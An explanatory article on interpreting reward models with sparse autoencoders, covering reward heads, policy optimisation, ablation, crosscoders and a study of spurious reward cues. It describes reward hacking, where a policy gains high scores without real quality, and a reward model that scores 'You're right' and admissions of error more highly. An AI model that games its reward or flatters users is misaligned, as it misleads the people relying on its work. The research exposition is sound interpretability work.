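# Sparse autoencoders and circuits in reward models: do the same features explain reward and policy behaviour?

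## Reward models, policies and sparse autoencoders

A reward model is a language model with a new output layer that gives a whole response a single numerical score instead of predicting the next word. Developers use the score to train another language model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and later to make ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Meta have used versions of it for Claude and Llama.

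A policy can learn whatever its reward model scores highly, including mistakes. Since 2023 researchers have therefore searched reward models for the internal features that raise or lower the score. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of simpler parts. The reward model and the policy often start from the same pretrained language model, the base model, or from relatives of different sizes, but training does not guarantee that the features that explain a score also explain why the trained policy writes as it does. Much of the work on this question relies on a short formula for a feature's effect on the score, which is exact only under conditions that ordinary reward models partly meet.

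### How a language model becomes a reward model

An ordinary language model ends in a matrix that turns an internal vector into one number for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers remove this matrix and attach a reward head, which consists of one vector w and one constant b. If h is the internal vector at the last token of the response, the score is

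r = w·h + b

where w·h, the dot product, means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that recurs in interpretability work, h and w have 4,096 entries each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this small linear head as the most common design.

The training data are comparisons. For InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In each pair one response is "chosen" and the other "rejected". The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that a person picks the first response:

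P(first over second) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 into about 73 per cent and a gap of 3 into about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the weights of the whole network, including the head, to reduce the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). *Skywork-Reward* (2024) used the same loss and also tried variants designed to push the two scores further apart. The labels are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and its reward models correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the choices made by labellers who had supplied no training data.

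The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores on the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The offset can even differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a response is good, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. OpenAI's researchers chose an offset that gave the labellers' own demonstrations an average score of zero.

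If a feature responds to the subject of the question and is equally active on both responses, it may add a lot to each score but nothing to the difference between them. Ranking features by their share of the raw score can therefore put it at the top even if it never affected which response scored higher.

### How a policy learns from the score

Policy training starts from a language model that already follows instructions tolerably well, the reference model π₀. The policy π is a copy of it, and the training changes the copy so as to maximise

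average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. With too small a penalty the policy has more room for reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by a route that does not give the quality the score was meant to measure.

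The objective has a known best solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. For two responses to one prompt Z cancels, and so does any offset that depends on the prompt alone. What remains is simple: the odds between the responses change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.3 in the score multiplies the odds by about 20. A feature that shifts the score only slightly can thus matter a lot to what the policy writes, at least at the optimum, which real training only approaches. Rafailov and colleagues also ran the formula backwards. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and the quantity β · log(π/π₀) then plays the part of the score.

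The solution specifies how probable each response should be but doesn't constrain the layers that produce those probabilities, so two policies could match it equally well with quite different internal features. The reward model can also differ in size from the policy. For example, OpenAI trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters against reward models of 6 billion.

The reward model and the policy also do different jobs, which matters for every comparison between them. A reward model takes in a finished response and outputs one number at the last token, while a policy predicts the next token at every position. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trained seven standard reward models, six from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and one from Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the better of two complete responses 84 to 94 per cent of the time, but only 48 to 60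 per cent of the time when given just the first half of each, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

The architecture does not require this. When Nikulkov added two terms to the loss that tie the output at each token to later outputs, accuracy at the halfway point rose to as much as 88.9 per cent and accuracy at the end barely changed. The usual training applies no loss to the outputs at earlier positions. (Process reward models, which are designed to score each step of a solution, are an exception.) The same feature on the fortieth token of a response can therefore directly change a policy's prediction of the forty-first token, but it affects a standard reward model's score only if later layers carry it to the last token.

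### The residual stream and sparse autoencoders

All these models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Those outputs come from attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token's stream separately. The vector h in the reward formula is the last token's stream after the last layer.

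The individual entries of this vector seldom mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, gives the same model. Interpretability researchers look for meaningful directions instead. They hypothesise that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

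A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding such directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a strength fᵢ, zero or positive, for each of a large number of features. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, c is a constant vector, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training balances a small squared distance between h and its reconstruction against a small number of active features. The original design limits the number of active features by penalising their strengths. The TopK variant keeps the K largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses TopK on Llama models, with sixteen times as many features as the stream has entries. A stream of 4,096 entries therefore has 65,536 features,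 of which at most 192 can be active on any token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Researchers, or another language model, choose a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at the texts on which a feature is most active. The label is a hypothesis, and it often fits weak activations poorly. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

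The reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that 1 to 15 per cent was unexplained for the smaller models it covers. These figures do not show how much of a reward score the features can account for, because the score depends on a single direction, w, while squared error weights all directions equally. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a low error does not directly measure whether a given quantity is still predictable from the reconstruction. An autoencoder could reconstruct 99 per cent of the variance and still lose much of the activations' component along w.

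### Ablation, patching, attribution and circuits

Finding a feature in a model does not show that the model's output depends on it. The crudest test is ablation, which sets the feature, or a whole component, to zero and measures how the output changes when the model is run again. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) raise two objections to this method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. First, zero has no special meaning for most activations, so the model may end up in a state it never reaches in normal use. Second, ablation removes everything the component carries, including information irrelevant to the question.

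Activation patching is more selective. To find where a language model stores a landmark's location, a researcher can run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so any effect must come from the landmark. Patching can also go in either direction, to restore a broken run or break a working one, and the results can differ. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one in a broken run has no effect. If either is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but breaking only one has no effect. An experiment in only one direction can therefore miss half of the components.

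Every training example for a reward model is already a pair, but these pairs suit this method less well than the Louvre and the Colosseum, which differ in one fact. A chosen and a rejected response usually differ in length, wording and content together.

Both tests are slow, because each component needs a fresh run of the model. Attribution is a faster substitute that estimates a component's share in the output without changing the computation. The common version multiplies a feature's strength by the slope of the output with respect to that strength, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation, because a slope is reliable only for small changes and setting a feature to zero is often a large one. In TopK autoencoders, a change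 in the input can also bring in features that had been just below the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) traces most of the change in feature strengths to such switches in the selection, which attributions miss if they are computed on the features active beforehand.

A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a published circuit is normally enough to produce the behaviour but has seldom been proven to be the smallest set that does.

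### From features to the score

The formula that joins the two halves takes two lines. Start from r = w·h + b and put the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of h:

r ≈ w·(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c) + b

r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + (w·c + b)

The last bracket is the same for every response. The reward weight of feature i, w·dᵢ, is how much the score changes per unit of that feature at the last layer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, points out that the main attraction of reward weights is that, once the autoencoder is trained, they can be computed by multiplying known vectors, without running the model on any text.

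An invented example shows how it works. Suppose three features are active at the last token of a response, and the constant is 0.2.

| Feature | Strength | Reward weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on topic" | 3.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| "apology" | 2.0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| "web address" | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The score is 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 1.4. Ablating "web address" removes its −1.5 and leaves 2.9.

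A competing response to the same prompt that was equally on topic, but had no apology or web address, would score 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. That is 0.3 higher than the original response, which corresponds to a 57 per cent chance that a person would choose it. "On topic" is tied for the largest contribution to the original score, but it adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference comes from the apology and the link.

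The formula is approximate because the autoencoder does not reconstruct h exactly. If e is the part of h that it misses, the true score also includes w·e, which no feature accounts for. Comparing the true score with the sum of the contributions measures this term.

Another gap comes from normalisation, a step between the last layer and the reward head in which the model divides h by a measure of h's size. Elhage and colleagues note that such a step can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. For one response this factor matters little, because it scales all contributions equally. It matters more in an ablation, because removing a feature changes the size of the vector. If removing "web address" cut that size by 10 per cent, the two remaining contributions would grow from a total of 2.7 to 3.0, and the score would be 3.2 instead of 2.9.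 Training the autoencoder on the vector after normalisation avoids the problem.

Zhang and colleagues avoid both gaps by building a different reward model. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attach an autoencoder's encoder there and place the reward head directly on the feature strengths. The score is then exactly a weighted sum of features, and changing one weight does not change the scores of responses where that feature is inactive. But the result explains only this purpose-built model, not the ordinary reward models that developers already use.

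### Why the same ablation at an earlier layer can give another number

Researchers often train autoencoders on middle layers, where features tend to be more abstract. The formula captures only part of these features' effect on the reward, because the reward head takes its input from the end of the stream. Multiplying w by a direction from layer 10, for example, measures only the direct path, which excludes any effect through later layers. A feature on any token but the last has no direct path and affects the reward only through later attention heads.

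In the invented response, an autoencoder at layer 10 might also have a "web address" feature, active on the tokens of the link. Setting this feature to zero leaves the characters of the link in the text, and later layers may pick them up by another route, so the last-layer "web address" feature might fall only from 1.5 to 1.0. If the later layers also used the link as evidence that the response dealt with the question, "on topic" might drop from 3.0 to 2.0. The new score would then be 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.4, the same as before. The ablation would appear to have no effect, although the layer-10 feature fed into two of the three contributions.

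Real networks behave this way, at least those that predict tokens. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, another compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation restores about 70 per cent of what was lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that changes in the final normalisation scaling also offset around 30 per cent of an attention head's direct effect on average, but warns that the amount is noisy and hard to summarise in one figure.

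Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that "repair" is the right word. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They gradually reduced this signal and measured the response of 81 later directions that it could affect. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the amount of signal removed. Of these, 52 moved against the signal and 16 moved with it, a ratio that partly reflects how the researchers chose the directions. A component that switches on to repair damage would stay unchanged until the damage reached some threshold, then change abruptly. These components were coupled to the signal all along, and weakening it reduced their opposition to it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent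 of the response in the cases they checked, far less than the earlier 30 per cent, although the tasks and measures differ. They argue that setting an activation to zero removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, so two ablations described in the same way may not be equivalent.

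## Three views on whether reward models and policies share features

Reward weights and ablations describe one model at a time. To test whether the same features explain a reward model's scores and a policy's writing, researchers must first decide when features in two models count as the same. They could require the features to have the same direction, be active on the same text, or have the same effect on the output. A pair of features can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

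### Same direction, same text, same effect

In a hypothetical case, reward models A and B and a policy are all trained from one base model and inherit the same feature, a direction that is active on bold text. A's labellers liked bold key terms and B's found them cluttered, so the feature's reward weight is +0.4 in A and −0.3 in B. The policy was trained on A's rewards and now writes more bold text than before.

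Suppose that a bold and a plain version of one answer differ only in this feature, which has a strength of 2.0 at the last token of the bold version. A scores the bold version 0.8 higher than the plain one, and B scores it 0.6 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's scores imply a 69 per cent chance that a person prefers the bold version, and B's imply a 35 per cent chance. With β at 0.5, the best policy for A's score multiplies the odds of the bold version by exp(0.8/0.5), or about 5.

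The feature has the same direction in all three models and is active on the same text, but its effect in A is the opposite of its effect in B. It is harder to say whether the feature has the same effect in the policy as in A, because A outputs a score and the policy outputs text. The nearest equivalent would be for the feature to raise A's score for bold text and also make the policy produce bold text. But the policy could have learned to produce bold text in another way. For example, a feature active on the user's question might now favour an opening bold marker, while the effect of the old bold-text feature is unchanged.

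In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a feature that is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text, in layer 3 of a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that reward models from this family rely on such formatting features to different degrees.

Real features can also be active on the same text but differ in their measured effects on the output. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, compares the features of two small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. One pair of features, active on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, had a correlation of 0.98 in when they were active but a negative correlation in their effects across the vocabulary. Most of that disagreement was noise, because both features strongly promoted the full stop that comes next and otherwise had small effects on tokens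 that were already implausible. When the researchers counted only the effect on the token that actually followed, features active on the same text mostly had the same effect too. This result comes from two models trained for the same task, so it may not hold for a reward model and a policy, which are trained for different tasks.

### Testing the direction by reusing a dictionary

To test for shared directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on one model and run it on another. They replace the second model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the output gets. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this at a middle layer of Mistral-7B and its chat version in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. The chat model's prediction loss was 1.70 with its original activations and 10.37 with them set to zero. Reconstructions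 from the base model's autoencoder gave a loss of 1.80, almost as good as the 1.78 from the chat model's own autoencoder. For a reward model, the test measures the change in the score instead of the prediction loss.

The borrowed dictionary did worse on other measures. It explained 60.9 per cent of the variance, against 69.2 per cent for the chat model's own dictionary, and needed 126 active features per token instead of 101. The number of active features matters because a dictionary of about 131,000 directions can rebuild almost any vector in a 4,096-dimensional space if enough of them are active at once. Kissane and colleagues also left out the tokens with the largest activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. These are less than 1 per cent of all tokens, but including them raised the squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. The transfer failed on a third model, Gemma v1 2B,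 whose weights had changed unusually far during chat training.

The test also assumes that the two models' internal spaces are laid out in the same way, which is plausible only if the models come from the same base. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that the features of two independently initialised transformers line up only after a rotation that looks random. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit a linear map with an offset between models of different sizes and use it to transfer the dictionary. Comparing a small reward model with a much larger policy would need a similar map.

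### Testing the text with a crosscoder

The simplest way to check whether two features are active on the same text is to run both models on it and correlate the strengths. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, builds the comparison into the training. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. For each token it computes one strength per feature from both models' activations, then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions:

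h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c (base model)

h′ ≈ f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + … + c′ (reward model)

The original training penalty for feature i is fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖), where the double bars mean the length of a vector. If the feature doesn't help to rebuild one of the models, the penalty shrinks its direction in that model towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

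A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only the reward model has it, and a value near 0 that only the base model does. For example, a length of 0.9 in the base model and 1.1 in the reward model gives 0.55. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula and counts values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and values above 0.9 as exclusive to the tuned model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains one crosscoder on three models and divides the size of a feature's direction in each model by the total across all three, so a feature that all three have equally gets a third for each. The paper compares a base model with two differently tuned versions of it, but the same setup would suit a base model, a reward model and a policy.

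The ratio doesn't measure the angle between the two directions. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found four to five thousand features exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) accordingly sorts shared features by whether the tuned model preserves, amplifies, weakens or redirects the base model's direction.

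The ratio also does not measure how the reward head weights a feature. A crosscoder trained on reward models A and B would give the bold-text feature a ratio near 0.5, even though the feature raises a response's reward in one model and lowers it in the other.

### Testing the effect by ablating in both models

Ablation addresses that gap. Removing the bold-text feature at the last layer should bring the score difference between the bold and plain versions to about zero, from +0.8 in A and −0.6 in B. In the policy, a researcher would remove the feature, generate new responses and count the bold passages. If the count doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because later layers may have compensated.

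Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask for activation tests as well as ablation. Activating the feature alone should produce the behaviour, and the effect should match the feature's label without affecting other things. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a direction from a tuned model to the activations of its base model. If the behaviour then appears, the base model could already produce it, and the tuning mainly changed when it does so.

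### The case for reuse

Researchers' views on whether reward models and policies share features fall into roughly three groups, though few of the researchers argue with one another directly. The oldest view is that reward training mostly reuses features from pretraining and gives them new weights. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) proposed this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, adding that the features might change a bit or combine differently. They called it an unsubstantiated hypothesis and did not test it, since their dictionaries came from the reward model alone.

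The best argument that reward models and policies share features is that preference data contains far less information than pretraining data. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and InstructGPT's labellers covered only tens of thousands of prompts. Pretraining covers hundreds of billions of tokens, and a model that predicts them well must already recognise apologies, web links and bold text. Changing how much each of these features affects the reward takes far less training than learning them from scratch. Two reward models could be identical up to the last layer and differ only in the reward head.

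The comparisons with chat models also suggest that features are shared. A dictionary trained on one version of a model works nearly as well on another version as one trained on that version, and only about 1 per cent of the crosscoder's features were exclusive to either version of Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning share most of their features with the base model. But all of these models still predict tokens, and a reward model might change more because its task is new. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies reward models directly and traces differences in what they favour to the probabilities that their base models assign to words.

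### The case for late divergence

A second view is that reward models keep their base model's features in the early layers and develop their own in the later ones. Sun and colleagues applied base-model dictionaries to a reward model and found that they worked well in layers 0 to 9 and much worse after that. They write that this difference "likely" reflects reward-model fine-tuning.

The reward model and the policy should share early features and differ most near the output. Both need the words, grammar and formatting that early layers extract. A base model's later layers use this information to predict the next token. Reward training doesn't require that prediction, so those layers are free to change. A policy must still predict the next token, and the KL penalty discourages large changes to its predictions. The reward weights also apply near the output, so if this argument is right, the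 features that are easiest to connect to the score are the least likely to exist in the policy.

Later layers may simply be harder for sparse autoencoders, which would also explain the evidence. Riggs and Brinkmann got worse dictionaries in later layers even though they trained them on the reward model itself. A few tokens with very large activations can also raise the error by orders of magnitude, as Kissane and colleagues saw. A fairer test would compare a borrowed dictionary with one trained on the model itself at each layer. Kissane and colleagues did that at layer 16 of their chat model, deeper than the point where the dictionaries in *SteerRM* stopped working, and the borrowed dictionary still worked well. This result is consistent with late divergence only if reward training changes the middle layers more than chat training does.

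### The case for doubt

Sceptics question the evidence for shared features, and their doubts could be justified even if reward models and policies share most of their features. Two models that process the same text will both have features for its length, language and layout. Those features will be active together whether or not the models use them for similar purposes. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward with 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. The high-reward solutions were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may track length rather than the quality of the reasoning.

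Two separately trained dictionaries can contain different features even when trained on the same model. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same data with another random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Crosscoders avoid this problem by training one dictionary on both models together, but they can exaggerate or miss differences between the models. Minder and colleagues show that the original penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model, while Kassem and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders overlook small changes with large effects on behaviour. Even when features are matched correctly, it remains a challenge to establish that they reflect real differences in how two models process information, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues say in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

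Intervention experiments provide the best evidence against these doubts. When Shi and colleagues switched off a small set of features in models trained by reinforcement learning, performance fell across a range of tasks. Amplifying the same features in the base models improved their performance. Changing features that merely happened to be active on the right text would not have these effects. The doubts are therefore strongest for studies that only compare activity, and much weaker for studies that change the same feature in both models.

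### What each view predicts

The researchers commit themselves to only some of these predictions, and the rest follow from their positions.

| | Reuse | Late divergence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features are found | Familiar concepts from pretraining with new reward weights | Familiar features early, new features for judging responses later | A mix that varies with the texts, the seed and the type of dictionary |
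| Whether dictionaries transfer | Yes, at most depths | Yes in early layers, no in later ones | Depends on the measure, and success does not show shared use |
| Where the score is computed | In existing circuits, which the reward head reweights | In later layers that reward training has rebuilt | Different methods point to different places |
| Where preferences originate | Largely in the base model | Largely in the preference data | Features alone cannot show this; it takes controlled retraining |
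| What the policy takes up | Stronger or weaker versions of the features that move the score | The rewarded behaviour, without the reward model's late features | Overlap that shared text alone could produce |

Some results would fit more than one view. If a formatting feature from layer 3 works in both the base model and the reward model, that would fit both reuse and late divergence, which differ only on deeper layers. The policy is the hardest case, because a policy trained on reward model A will write more bold text under all three views. To tell the views apart, a researcher would have to find the feature that raises A's score, ablate its counterpart in the policy, and check whether the extra bold text disappears while the rest of the writing stays the same.

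## What moves the score in a small preference model

The first sparse autoencoder studies of reward models covered only which features raise or lower the score in a single network, with no second model for comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Features in Reward Models* describes a hackathon project from October 2023, in which Wright and Smith trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 10 of a reward model made from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. They ablated the features one at a time and sorted them by their effect on the score. Most of the strongest features lowered it, including features for politics, fighting and pregnancy. Wright and Smith had given these features only a "cursory glance", and planned a proper test using two responses to a question about pregnancy with the same content, one in plain terms and one in euphemisms.

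Logan Smith, who also publishes as Logan Riggs, ran tests of that kind the following year with Jannik Brinkmann. Their study, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, was the first detailed look at such features. Both the model and the dictionaries are small by current standards.

### The model and the search

The reward model has about 7 billion parameters, and Riggs believed its developers had started from GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They trained it on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which has about 160,000 pairs of AI assistant responses, each marked with the one a person chose.

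Brinkmann trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features each on the residual stream at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations. He used the gated design that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The usual penalty on feature strengths makes an autoencoder underestimate them. A gated autoencoder calculates which features are active separately from how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first calculation. This helps with ablation, because setting an underestimated feature to zero removes too little of its contribution.

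GPT-J has 28 layers, so none of the six dictionaries sits next to the reward head, and reward weights alone would not have been enough. Riggs and Brinkmann had to measure each effect by running the rest of the network, and they narrowed the field in four steps:

1. They removed the longest conversations and scored both responses in every remaining pair.
2. They kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap between the chosen and the rejected response.
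3. They used attribution patching to estimate how much the score would change without each of the 32,000 features, and kept the 300 with the largest estimates.
4. They ablated those 300 one at a time, ran the model again and recorded the actual change.

Attribution patching, the slope-based shortcut described earlier, can be badly wrong when it relies on a single slope. Suppose a feature has a strength of 8, and it lowers the score by 0.5 per unit up to a strength of 4 but has no further effect above 4. Removing it would raise the score by 2, but the slope at 8 is zero, so the simple estimate is zero. Integrated gradients average the slopes at several strengths between zero and the actual one. With four steps, at strengths of 7, 5, 3 and 1, the slopes are 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Their average is −0.25, so the estimate for removing all 8 units is a rise of 2, which is correct. Riggs and Brinkmann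 also used four steps. With the shortlist, their search took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate every feature.

The second step matters most for interpreting the results, because it uses only the 2,000 pairs on which the model's two scores differ most, little more than 1 per cent of the dataset. The search could easily miss features that determine which response scores higher when the scores are close, and Riggs and Brinkmann say that it would have missed many features that affect the reward.

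### Five cues and what ablation left unexplained

Feature 11612 at layer 12 is active on "know" after "I don't". In one pair from the dataset, the response that the labeller preferred contains this phrase and scores 4.79. Removing the feature raises that score to 6.02 but doesn't change the score of the rejected response, which doesn't activate the feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise of 1.23 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 3.4, so in this pair the feature had been lowering the score of the labeller's choice.

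Riggs and Brinkmann then wrote their own prompts. When "I don't know" was the intended answer, it scored −7.19, lower than the irrelevant sentence "Paris is the capital of France." and a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature raised the score of every response on which it was active but did not close the gap. The responses also differed in punctuation, and those with punctuation scored higher.

The second cue is repetition. Removing the main feature for repeated text left a score gap between a repetitive response and a similar one without the repetition. A search for related features found feature 18119, which is active on punctuation after repeated text. The cosine similarity between the two features' directions was 0.14, well above the 0.016 or so typical of random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Removing both features equalized the scores of three of the four responses compared.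 In a wider test with five prompts and four paraphrases, ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the control responses. This is good evidence that the features track repetition, but part of the score gap remained after the researchers removed the next few features on the list.

Web addresses lowered the score through a group of features with very similar directions, including one for "://" after "https" and one for the slash after ".com". A response with a made-up link scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris, and removing the five strongest features in the group did not raise its score to the same level.

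The other two cues raise the score. Adding an unprompted "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." made a correct answer score higher. Riggs and Brinkmann found four features behind this: one for "Thank you", two for parts of "No problem" and one for the punctuation between them. They tried the phrases in several positions around two wordings of the answer. Removing the features returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two of the edited versions. In another, the score fell a long way but stayed above that of the plain answer. The controls' scores did not change.

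Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score, on the question about Paris and on others about Mark Twain, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing one feature for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right" reversed only part of the gain.

The features affect the score, but in most of these tests something else does too, and Riggs and Brinkmann do not quantify the overall remainder. They give several possible reasons for it. The dictionary may split one concept among many features, so that removing a few leaves the rest. The autoencoders were not trained to preserve differences in the score. Editing the text is also a different intervention from ablating a feature. To test a feature for exclamation marks, one could delete the mark or replace it with a full stop, but either edit also changes other features, some of which affect the score themselves.

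Features for film titles and famous people ranked high in the search, but adding such names to a prompt did not change the score as expected. Riggs later suspected that these features belong to a group of features for items in a list, which he had not tried to vary.

### Whether reading the examples would have been enough

A commenter on the study asked whether sparse autoencoders were needed to find the five cues. Developers already read high-scoring responses, notice that they are longer or contain more thanks, and test this by lengthening a response or adding a thank-you. They have found strong spurious cues this way, especially length.

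Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and also help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also remove the final full stop, and a list of the features that changed would show this. But he rated his own method poorly for finding spurious features in a large dataset without a starting hypothesis. The study did not compare features with the simpler approach, so nobody had yet measured this possible advantage.

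Later work makes the commenter's doubt look reasonable. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, generated explanations for each pair and filtered them with counterfactual tests. It found six potential routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on rewritten examples then made three reward models more robust to such cues. This is close to an automated version of what the commenter described. The five cues in the GPT-J model are all visible in the text, but sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding cues that a reader wouldn't think to look for. They can also be used on the preference data itself, as in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

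### How much to blame the model and its data

Gwern, a writer on AI, objected in the comments that the features were very superficial. A language model can recall plenty of useful web addresses, so penalizing all of them seems like a bad thing for a reward model to learn. He asked whether sparse autoencoders can only show simple features and miss more complex ones that compensate, or whether this kind of preference learning is "really just that dumb".

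Riggs attributed the problems mostly to the model, which was small, trained on inconsistent data, and poor at separating chosen from rejected responses. He would have been very surprised to find the same problems in the reward model behind ChatGPT. He accepted part of the point about the method, agreeing that several features with similar directions, like those for web addresses, may be fragments of one structure that a better kind of dictionary would keep together.

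Another commenter, nostalgebraist, counted strings in the HH training data. The counts allow a rough check on how much the data justify.

| String | Only in the rejected response | Only in the preferred response | Penalty that the counts alone would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 940 pairs | 199 pairs | 1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 230 pairs | 165 pairs | 0.33 |

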